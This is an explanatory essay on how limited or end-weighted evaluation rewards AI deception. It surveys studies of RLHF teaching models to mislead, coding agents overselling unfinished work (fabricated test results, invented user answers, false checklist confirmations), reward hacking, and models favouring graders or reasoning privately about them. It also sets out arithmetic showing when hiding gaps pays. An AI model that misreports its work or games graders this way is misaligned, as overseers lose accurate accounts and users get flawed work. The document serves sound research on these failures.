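An evaluator who assumes the middle went as well as the ending overestimates the staged run by 72. If the steady robot is the best available, the robot that produced the staged run shows deceptive inflation. An evaluator who infers nothing about the middle from the ending still prefers the staged run, because the last step is the only difference they can see.

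To prefer the steady robot, the evaluator would have to expect especially good endings to follow worse work. Lang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about what they see, the average judged score equals the average true return. They call this case unrealistic. The policy also keeps changing during training, so the evaluator's knowledge of it would go out of date. Good endings might follow good work at first, and the evaluator would be right to trust them until the policy learned to produce the endings without the work.

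A less extreme version reproduces the end-weighted score exactly. Suppose the evaluator misses a random fraction b of the steps before the last, and imagines each missing step to be as good as the last one. Their average score per step is then:

b × end + (1 − b) × mean

This is the formula for H with no weight on the peak. A weight of 0.4 on the ending therefore has the same average effect as an evaluator missing 40% of the earlier steps and filling the gaps from the ending.

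The comparison with blindness suggests that policies might accept a worse result in order to leave evidence of earlier work. The household robot could spread the washed plates over the table instead of putting them in the cupboard, so that someone who saw only the end would know it had washed them. That would be overjustification if the household wanted the plates put away.

The theorem applies even to someone who watches the whole run and then scores it with H, because its proof needs only one judged score for each run, whatever the source. With a = b = 0.4, multiplying H by the ten steps to match the scale of the return gives 85.6 for the staged run and 60 for the steady one, so the staged run again shows deceptive inflation. But the theorem therefore doesn't separate an evaluator who missed the middle from one who saw it and gave it little weight.

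An evaluator who neglects the middle of a run may still be able to describe it, just as the cold-water students knew which trial was longer, but an evaluator who never saw the middle can't. This matters for training because a policy that exploits neglect can be careless in full view, where a second person who rated every step would catch it, whereas one that exploits a blocked camera could fool everyone who watches through that camera.

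If a robot breaks a bowl midway through a task and sweeps away the pieces, an evaluator who sees only the end will never know. Training on that evaluator's judgments would not penalise any harm that left no trace. An evaluator who gives most weight to peaks may remember little except the broken bowl, so training on their judgments would mainly fail to penalise repeated, undramatic carelessness.

The word "deceptive" also fits neglect less well. Lang and colleagues base their term on a philosophical definition of deception that requires "the systematic inducement of false beliefs". Someone who knows that the robot was careless and still gives it a high mark has overvalued its behaviour, but may have no false belief about what it did.

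### People checking answers and programs

Lang and colleagues used only simulated evaluators. Wen and colleagues tested real people, who spent 150 hours in total judging the work of language models before and after RLHF. The models are old and small by current standards. They were versions of Llama 2 for question answering and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with about seven billion parameters.

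Each question was about a passage, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering decided whether Python programs solved algorithmic problems, and could write and run their own tests.

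The researchers used 250 questions for each task and paid evaluators more for correct judgments. Evaluators never saw the same question twice, and nobody told them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The question-answering model was trained in two versions with different reward models. Wen and colleagues fitted one to people's judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of task, and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two models. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. In every case, correctness barely changed after RLHF, but people approved more of the outputs and made more mistakes:

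| Measure | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of judgments that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The damage is clearest in the last row, where false approvals rose by about 24 percentage points for answers under either reward model and by about 18 points for programs. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates from questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so changes in which questions it could answer don't explain the rise. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

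The evaluators didn't seem to be trying less hard. They used the full three minutes allowed for answers both before and after RLHF. For programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (an average of 558 of the 600 seconds allowed, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 76% of evaluators on questions and 90% on programs, so a few unusually gullible people don't explain the result. With only ten programming evaluators, however, the average rise in error rate on programs was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

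The evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Before RLHF, the model often invented irrelevant evidence for a wrong answer, or argued for one option and ended up supporting the other. After RLHF, it invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its arguments were more consistent. Wrong programs written after RLHF often passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while earlier ones typically failed the first. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. In one case, evaluators quickly found the mistake in a clearly organized program that passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but accepted a tangled one that passed only 26.8%.

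Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether each answer or program was correct, then had people judge the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused much of the problem.

Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect flawed programs. This kind of probe could almost perfectly identify flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF model.

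### Criticism of the question-answering experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that faults in the training set-up may have caused much of this effect. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but object that the experiment provides little evidence about how strongly standard RLHF, trained on paid annotators' judgments, leads models to do so.

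Chandna and colleagues inspected the code for question answering and found that neither reward model received the passage during reinforcement learning. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the policy's response, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. The policy received only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set as lacking enough information to identify the correct answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

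They then gave both models the full passages, which required switching from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer. With the general reward model, accuracy now rose along with reward during training, from 49% to 72%, instead of staying near 50%.

When Chandna and colleagues took the full passages away again but kept their other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, as one would expect. But it no longer fell as the reward increased. Although they treat the original fall as a sign of reward hacking and attribute it entirely to the missing text, this result shows that the new model or the new prompts must also have mattered. They didn't have the computing budget to test these separately.

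They also didn't repeat the human evaluation. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives many wrong answers, and RLHF could have made those answers more convincing even as overall accuracy improved. Measuring false approvals after the repairs would show whether this happened with the general reward model. They didn't retrain with the task-specific reward model, which has similar faults.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that developers without much computing power may face the same problem. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long text. They also think it is useful to study how such training details affect deception.

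This reply makes the experiment more relevant to partial observation but less informative about ordinary RLHF. A reward model that never sees the passage resembles an evaluator who never sees the middle of a run. In both cases, training can reward work for looking good when nobody has checked it. But the human evaluators could consult the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it replaced. The results can't show how much misleading behaviour would remain if the reward model had seen the passage too.

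The programming result is harder to explain away. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code that people struggled to read. Chandna and colleagues think this could explain part of the effect, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it. The reward also resembled real evaluators' checks, since both relied on a few simple tests.

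### Whether the position of a flaw matters

In both tasks, shallow checking was enough for the tricks to succeed, even if people gave no extra weight to peaks or endings. The evaluators could reread an argument or rerun a program, whereas a person judging a robot from memory can't go back to the middle of the run.

Wen and colleagues described what kinds of flaws people missed, but didn't vary where the flaws occurred. In question answering, a wrong choice always came before the argument supporting it. Evaluators might have been swayed by how the argument ended, by its most impressive piece of evidence or by its general tone. To separate these influences, researchers could place the same false quotation at the beginning, middle or end of otherwise identical arguments and compare how often people approve each version.

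## Final reports that look better than the work

Language models can now work as agents, which edit files, run programs and search the web. An agent may spend hours on a task and leave a record of thousands of commands and results, then finish with a message telling the user what it did. Someone who doesn't have time to read the record has to judge the work by that message. The table-clearing robot had to straighten the chairs to make a good last impression, but an agent that ends with a report can make one by describing work it never did.

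An accurate closing message covers the middle of a run as well as the end, so a reader who trusts it may lose very little and isn't necessarily repeating the cold-water students' mistake. The problem is *overselling*, when an agent tells the user that the work is better, more complete or better checked than the record supports. Training that rewards reports for sounding complete could make overselling more common, which would be deceptive inflation if graders then overestimated the work more.

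Some simple arithmetic shows when overselling pays. Suppose a grader takes off 2 marks when a report admits that part of the task is missing. If the report hides the gap, the grader notices it a quarter of the time and again takes off 2 marks. Admitting the gap costs 2 marks, while hiding it costs 0.5 on average. Honesty would score better only if the grader took off more than 8 marks for a hidden gap. In general, hiding a gap pays if:

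c × D < d

Here c is the chance that the grader finds a hidden gap, D is the deduction for a hidden gap and d is the deduction for an admitted one. A grader who deducts the same amount for both therefore rewards hiding gaps unless they find every hidden gap.

The same grader may also discourage the agent from trying the hard parts. Suppose a failed attempt leaves an error that the grader is certain to see and will deduct 2 marks for. Trying the part then earns more marks on average than quietly skipping it only if the attempt succeeds more than 75% of the time. These marks are invented, but they illustrate how ordinary grading could favour both skipping hard work and keeping quiet about it.

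### One researcher's experience

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes this combination in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), which is mostly about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models. When he gave Opus 4.5 a large, loosely specified task, it fairly consistently left parts undone and then claimed to have finished.

Agents often ended with a long list of completed work, sometimes with tick marks, which gave Greenblatt little information but implied that everything was done. The missing parts tended to be the harder ones, where it wasn't obvious whether the agent had finished. Some agents left the problems out of the message. Others mentioned them vaguely, for example in a limitations section that didn't make clear that the agent had skipped part of the task. Greenblatt almost never saw an agent say that it might have done a poor job.

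In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to make a program interruptible and convert it to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The agent also didn't add the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its final report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

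In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the job was done, although the script had printed errors showing that it failed.

Greenblatt calls the general pattern *apparent-success-seeking*, in which the agent tries to appear to have done well on many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He thinks the main cause is poor grading during training on tasks that are hard to check. He suspects that most of the behaviour comes from a jumble of tendencies that scored well in training, and he doesn't regard it as deliberate sabotage. Anthropic's models often wrote extremely misleading reports on very hard tasks, but he hasn't seen them tell direct and obviously intentional lies.

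This is one user's experience rather than a measured rate. Greenblatt says his way of working probably makes the problems more common and more visible, because he often gives agents very difficult or hard-to-check tasks outside ordinary software engineering and leaves them to run unsupervised. He expects far fewer problems when people work closely with an agent on typical programming. In many of his examples, he can't tell how much of the problem was that the agent lacked the skill to do better.

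He also sees about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using agents, and about a 45% chance that it will have almost disappeared. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for the models he used. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work isn't much easier than doing it.

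### Overselling in real coding sessions

Greenblatt's account prompted a larger, more systematic study by the research organization Transluce, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). It covers about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

Transluce counts an agent as overselling if its messages would lead a reasonable user to believe that things are materially better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the evidence in the session supports. The agent need not have intended to mislead anyone, but an accurate account must have been easy to give. Overselling takes three forms:

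- The agent reports that something works when it didn't or couldn't check.
- It announces success and leaves out errors that appeared during the work.
- It claims to have done work, run tests or obtained results when it hadn't.

A case is severe if the conduct is flagrant, as when an agent invents test results, or if the consequences are serious, as when an agent gives a false report about untested code that users already rely on. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a product, but its question tool was broken and all 16 answers came back empty. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the link was behind a sign-in page the agent couldn't get past. The agent had written the link and seen the update go live, so Transluce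 considers this case borderline rather than severe.

Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, judged the sessions. To write its instructions, the researchers gave another model a description of overselling and some annotated sessions, then revised its draft by hand. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions and compared the verdicts with a small set of their own. For cases that Opus 5 called severe, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol make the best case that the agent had not oversold its work, then decide whether the verdict should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

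This second check could remove false alarms but couldn't find severe cases the judge had missed. An agent's own account of its work can sway automated judges, so it matters that the instructions required Opus 5 to compare each claim with what the agent did and the results it received.

Opus 5 found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions (about 86) but in only 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions (about four). The combined rate was just over 1%. Differences in users, tasks or models might explain the gap.

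The 1.8% covers more than closing messages, because the judge also considered all other messages to the user, documentation and the descriptions attached to code changes. It also leaves out much of what Greenblatt complained about. A gap didn't count if the agent mentioned it anywhere in the same message, even briefly or faintly. Transluce chose not to measure laziness and found omissions hard to detect, because spotting one can mean checking the whole session. The low rate is therefore compatible with the much more frequent problems Greenblatt described.

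The study can't show which models oversell most. Each model's sessions were a different, non-random set, and people use different models for different jobs. A model that people chose for long, difficult tasks would have more opportunities to oversell, even if it were no more prone to it. Transluce says a fair comparison would require giving every model the same tasks.

### Developers' tests and independent evaluations

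Developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, describing the tests they ran on it. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a test that nearly isolates the closing message. Anthropic gives the model a ready-made record of a coding session and asks it to summarize the work. The record contains failures that a user would probably miss, such as failed tests or missing features. Opus 4.8 failed to disclose the problems only 3.7% of the time. Another test measures how often a model notices that an analysis is questionable but reports its numbers anyway. Opus 4.8 was the first model never to do this, while Opus 4.5, the model behind many of Greenblatt's complaints, had been especially prone to it.

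*Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic also claims Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. But users can't tell from that ratio alone how often it still happens. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists failures from the system card, including made-up verification and a claim to be watching proposed code changes when the model wasn't.

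The 3.7% figure may also be a poor guide to long tasks. In that test, the model summarizes a record that already contains the failures. In real use, the same agent decides which parts of the task to skip, how thoroughly to check its work and what to say about it, and it may be close to its limits when it writes the report. A model could summarize a supplied record well and still oversell its own work after several hours.

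Results for other recent models are mixed, and a model may become more honest in its reports without cheating less. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports large reductions in important omissions and misleading claims about the model's own actions. It also reports that the model occasionally reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work without including this in its visible reasoning. Greenblatt notes that the model still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

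In the system card for Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up factual claims slightly more often. These findings concern answers to questions, not claims to have finished a task, but they suggest that a more capable model doesn't always report its uncertainty better.

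Greenblatt gives two reasons to be cautious about developers' results. Companies work to improve their scores on their own tests, and those improvements may not carry over to other uses. A fixed set of tasks also gets easier for models as they improve, but he sees most of the problems on tasks near the limit of what a model can do.

There is less independent evidence about false reports than about cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarizes an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. A solution obtained by cheating looks better than the work behind it, but the cheating rate doesn't measure overselling, because an agent could cheat and admit it in its report.

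### Why agents might oversell

Greenblatt favors the explanation that hard-to-check work was graded poorly. Such grading could reward hidden gaps, because graders who read little beyond the closing message rarely discover what it leaves out. But he inferred this from how the models behave, not from details of how Anthropic trained them. Experiments by Wen and colleagues offer indirect support, since people approved more wrong answers and programs after the model was trained with RLHF. However, those people judged the answers and programs themselves, not an agent's report on hours of work.

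Rogero describes another experiment, in which Anthropic found that learning to cheat during training made a model much more likely to misbehave in other ways, including deception. RLHF then removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Perhaps human feedback worked where people could easily see what was wrong, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because conversations and complex tasks differ in many other ways.

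Automated graders could create the same incentive without any human bias towards endings. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using the older model Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to resolve issues in real software projects. It passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). METR reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged as they stood.

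A grader that relied only on such tests would reward working code and ignore whatever else the submission needed. The agent would have no incentive to do the rest, or to mention that it was missing. This study had a small sample and measured the quality of code, not the honesty of reports. It shows that the tests miss some of what a submission needs, but not that training on them causes agents to oversell their work.

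A simpler explanation is that agents lack the skill to see what is wrong with their work. Transluce tried to exclude such cases by requiring that an accurate report be easy to give. When Greenblatt asked agents whether they had followed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. This suggests that they had the information when they wrote their reports, but the question might also have prompted them to look again or hinted at the answer. Greenblatt noticed that asking an agent to look for problems sometimes led it to assume there was one. Asking the same question after fully completed tasks would show how often agents report gaps that don't exist.

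Lack of skill is also a poor explanation for Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 gave confident answers when it was unsure, because the model had some information about its uncertainty but left it out of those answers. Still, lack of skill may explain why an agent leaves work unfinished, even if something else explains why it doesn't report the unfinished work.

Long tasks can also run into the limits of a model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 declare a task finished just before its window of 200,000 tokens ran out. Opus 4.6, which has a window of a million tokens, showed similar but milder behaviour, which tended to start around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. He suggests that if runs that reached the limit failed, training may have rewarded finishing early. This could explain why agents stop too soon, but not why they don't say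 so, since one sentence could usually tell the user what is missing.

Overselling could also be mostly a fixed habit. Training may have taught a model to finish with a confident list of achievements, and it may keep doing so even for users who clearly want something else. The results of Greenblatt's attempts to stop the behaviour fit this view. He told agents to work thoroughly and not stop early, but they often ignored him. He then set up his software so that agents had to confirm they had completed a checklist before they could stop, but they sometimes confirmed this without completing it.

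Other evidence suggests that models adapt to whoever is judging them. *Why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model on different assumptions about what users, developers and graders wanted, then tested what it did when these conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader wanted, and more so as training progressed. Greenblatt's agents also responded much more readily to a hint from him than to an objection from an AI reviewer.

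Neither experiment measured overselling in reports to users, so some of it could still be fixed habit. A model might end every report with the same reassuring list out of habit, but decide whether to skip a difficult part based on how likely someone is to notice. The difference matters to developers because more careful readers would have little immediate effect on a fixed habit, while a model that adapts might be honest about whatever those readers check and oversell the rest.

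### Experiments that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts that a different change would affect overselling:

| Explanation | Change | Expected effect on overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Graders see only the closing message | Let them see the full record during training | It rises less, or falls |
| Automated graders miss certain flaws | Use graders that detect those flaws | It falls for those flaws |
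| The agent can't see what is missing | Give it an accurate list of gaps before it writes the report | It falls sharply |
| The context window is nearly full | Repeat the task with more room left | It falls |
| Reports follow a fixed habit | Tell the agent that the user will check the full record | It hardly changes |

The most informative experiment would train copies of the same model on the same tasks, with some graders seeing only the final message and others also seeing the full record. Half of the graders in each group could be people and half automated. The researchers would save each copy at regular intervals and test it on new tasks for which they knew exactly what a complete solution required.

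If overselling increased only in the copies whose graders saw just the closing message, the graders' limited view would be the likely cause. If it increased equally under human and automated graders, human memory would not be needed to explain it. If it increased in every copy, including those whose graders saw everything, that would suggest that graders were neglecting the record or that something else in training was responsible.

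The main measurement should be the share of unfinished parts that the report doesn't disclose. Suppose a set of tasks has 100 parts. Early in training, the agent leaves 40 unfinished and hides 10 of them. Later, it leaves 20 unfinished and again hides 10. The share of unfinished parts it hides has doubled from 25% to 50%, but a count of hidden parts would miss this change.

Even this experiment wouldn't show whether graders give the report extra weight because it comes last. To test that, researchers could give all graders the same record and report, but put the report first for some and last for others. Higher marks when a flattering report came last would show that its position matters. If the marks were the same, graders would probably be relying on the report because it is a convenient summary, and an agent could oversell its work just as effectively at the beginning.

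## Judging by results, and judging later

A user who doesn't trust an agent's closing report can ignore it and check whether the program runs, or wait to judge until they have used the program for a week. Both approaches could be called outcome-focused, but they fail in different ways. Judging a run by its visible result misses whatever that result doesn't show. Waiting for consequences reveals some of what was missed, but only if the consequences appear in time and somebody notices them.

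### Luck averages out, but hidden costs don't

Suppose the household can choose between two policies for its robot. The careful policy clears the table in 80% of runs and never does any damage. The careless one clears it in 90% of runs, but in half of all its runs it chips the undersides of some plates. If a cleared table is worth 1 and the chips cost 0.3, the average true values are:

careful: 0.80

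careless: 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75

An evaluator who checks only whether the table is clear will score the policies at 0.80 and 0.90, and so prefer the careless one.

An evaluator who judges more runs is more likely to make this mistake. If the evaluator sees one run of each policy, the careless one gets the better result 18% of the time, the careful one does 8% of the time, and otherwise they tie. After 100 runs of each, the careless policy has more successes about 97% of the time. An evaluator who also counted the chips would need about 400 runs of each to be equally sure of the right answer, because the policies' true values are so close.

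Noticing some of the damage may not be enough either. If the evaluator notices the chips in a fraction c of the runs where they occur, the careless policy scores 0.90 − 0.15c, which is below 0.80 only when c is more than two thirds.

There is direct evidence that training on results leaves such problems in place. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained small language models on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The tasks had rules that didn't affect success, such as not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode.

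On TerminalBench, where agents run real shell commands, outcome-only training produced an average of 3.71 harmful actions per episode. Adding a penalty for such actions reduced the average to 0.66. The success rate was 12.2% without the penalty and 9.7% with it, a difference within the variation between training runs. Both rates are so low that the experiment is weak evidence about capable agents. The rewards came from automatic checks rather than people, although a person who looked only at results would give much the same rewards.

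The training method compares several runs of the same task and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If only success is rewarded and every run succeeds, all the runs receive the same reward, so the method does not favour those that followed the rules.

Completion rates can also mislead outside training. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared tasks whose instructions stated constraints ambiguously with tasks whose instructions omitted them. When the constraints were omitted, agents' completion rate was 5.2 percentage points higher, but their compliance was 41.9 points lower. Agents can't be expected to follow rules they were never given, but someone who checked only completion would conclude that the less informative instructions worked better. Agents may also break rules they know about. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether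 agents violate constraints they understand in order to improve a performance measure.

### Outcome bias with few runs

An evaluator who watches the whole run and tries to judge the quality of the work can still be swayed by its result. Suppose they correctly value the two policies at 0.80 and 0.75, but add 0.1 whenever the table ends up clear. They still score the careful policy higher on average, at 0.88 to 0.84. But if they see only one run of each, they choose the careless policy 18% of the time, because it succeeds and the careful one fails. With ten runs of each, they choose the careless policy less than 1% of the time. The bonus would have to exceed 0.5 to reverse the average ranking.

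Mild outcome bias therefore does the most harm when there are few judgments to average, and rare disasters are the hardest case. If a shortcut causes a disaster once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that none of 100 judged runs will end in one. An evaluator who judges only by results would then approve of the shortcut, however bad the disaster would be.

In one experiment, Baron and Hershey described a man who turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, even though they knew the odds and knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated Baron and Hershey's medical experiment with 692 people and found the bias again. It appeared even among those who said that outcomes shouldn't count,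 so telling evaluators to ignore luck may not be enough.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people naturally compare a decision with what might have happened otherwise, and may prefer the one with the lower payoff if its alternatives look better. But luck can affect this comparison too. When the man in Baron and Hershey's story kept the $200, people rated his choice at 15.1 if they learned the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if it would have won.

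Judging a decision by its outcome isn't always a bias. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes are reasonable evidence when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead the evaluator. Someone who depends on an AI system's own account of its work is in a similar position, and may judge that work better by waiting to see the results.

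### Ratings that rest on a forecast

A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation hasn't yet used what they bought. Their rating depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and much of what they know about it came from the chatbot, which can shift their expectations with every answer. In the driving study by Dandekar and colleagues, introductory videos were enough to change what people expected of a simulated car.

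Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of valuing such a conversation:

foresight value = expected utility, given what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what a world model predicts

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. The claim can't raise the hindsight value in the same way, because the television still lacks the feature. It can affect the hindsight value only by changing what the customer chooses, and it will probably make that choice worse.

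In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer makes a decision after each conversation, and a world model simulates the consequences. The evaluator sees these consequences before judging the service. Because they are simulated, training doesn't require real people to make bad purchases.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The customer always had three options, each with a price and eight other features. The chatbot could see all the details, while the customer had to ask. The chatbots were Llama 2 with seven billion parameters and Llama 3 with eight billion, both small and old by current standards. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer, predicted the consequences and chose which of two conversations gave better service. It supplied 10,000 training comparisons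 for each setting.

The measure of true utility was 0 if the customer chose nothing and −1 if their choice did not meet their requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid.

In one test conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. The chatbot's information showed that the sets priced at $1,807 and $1,475 could do this, but didn't specify whether the $953 set could. After ordinary RLHF, the chatbot said all three could, and the customer chose the cheapest. After training with hindsight, it said 3D support wasn't specified for the cheapest set and recommended the $1,475 one. That choice has a utility of 1, compared with 0.82 for the $1,807 set.

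The table shows results for Llama 2 in the shopping setting, with satisfaction ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, while DPO does not use one. With *partial hindsight*, the evaluator learned only some of the facts, such as whether the chosen product met the requirement.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
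| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. Average utility was −0.71, which is worse than if no customer had bought anything, and means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. Training with hindsight feedback made utility positive but lowered satisfaction, so a developer who tracked only satisfaction would have rejected the better chatbot. For restaurant and course advice, ordinary RLHF also raised immediate satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight training raised utility.

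Hindsight training on shopping conversations also raised Llama 3's accuracy on tests for hallucination, which means stating things that are false or unsupported. Its average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF on shopping conversations, and 0.50 after hindsight training.

### The human study

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to use shopping chatbots based on Llama 3, some trained with immediate feedback and some with partial hindsight. Each person received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

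| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the chatbots apart when they gave their first ratings. For the chatbot trained with immediate feedback, those ratings had no significant correlation with true utility either.

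This is good evidence that an immediate rating can miss a large difference in the quality of advice. It is weaker evidence about training on human hindsight, because the simulated evaluator supplied the training judgments and people tested only the finished chatbots. In a separate check, the simulator agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but a simulator that agreed only 90% of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of matching all ten. Participants also shopped for assigned requirements and didn't have to live with what they bought.

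The study also doesn't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of information. An evaluator who could see the product details at the end of the conversation would have caught a false claim immediately. Comparing such an evaluator's judgments with hindsight judgments would show how much the delay contributed.

A similar gap may exist in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Some users who sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the study doesn't show that these users had given high ratings.

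### Assumptions and limits

Liang and colleagues prove that a judgment based on enough of the consequences will be close to one based on all of them. If the evaluator sees N steps after the interaction, ignoring the rest changes the difference between two runs' returns by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the rewards span a range of 1 and γ is 0.9, the largest possible error is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. If γ is 0.99, the largest possible error is still about 60 after fifty steps and takes more than 750 steps to fall to 0.05. The theorem is therefore little reassurance to people who care about harms far beyond the chosen horizon.

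It also assumes that the evaluator follows the standard comparison formula and adds up everything they see. An evaluator who gives extra weight to endings doesn't do this, and if shown more steps, will just overweight a different ending.

An evaluator with partial hindsight can also miss costs that have already occurred. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models at $950 and $770 both had them, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, which the customer bought. That purchase had a utility of 0.81, and the cheaper model would have scored 1. An evaluator who learned only that the dishwasher had adjustable racks would have no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of partial hindsight. Like the robot's chipped plates, the overpayment doesn't show in the result.

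Simulated consequences add another risk, because the chatbot could benefit from the world model's mistakes. If the world model wrongly predicted that cheap dishwashers never break, the chatbot could get more reward by steering customers towards them, without saying anything false. Liang and colleagues argue that such mistakes needn't give the chatbot a reason to lie, because they don't depend on what it says. This requires keeping the conversation out of the world model's input, which wouldn't prevent the steering.

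Trying to improve a world model with human comparisons could make it worse. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes training an initially accurate model on comparisons from a truthful judge. The training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occur in the situation.

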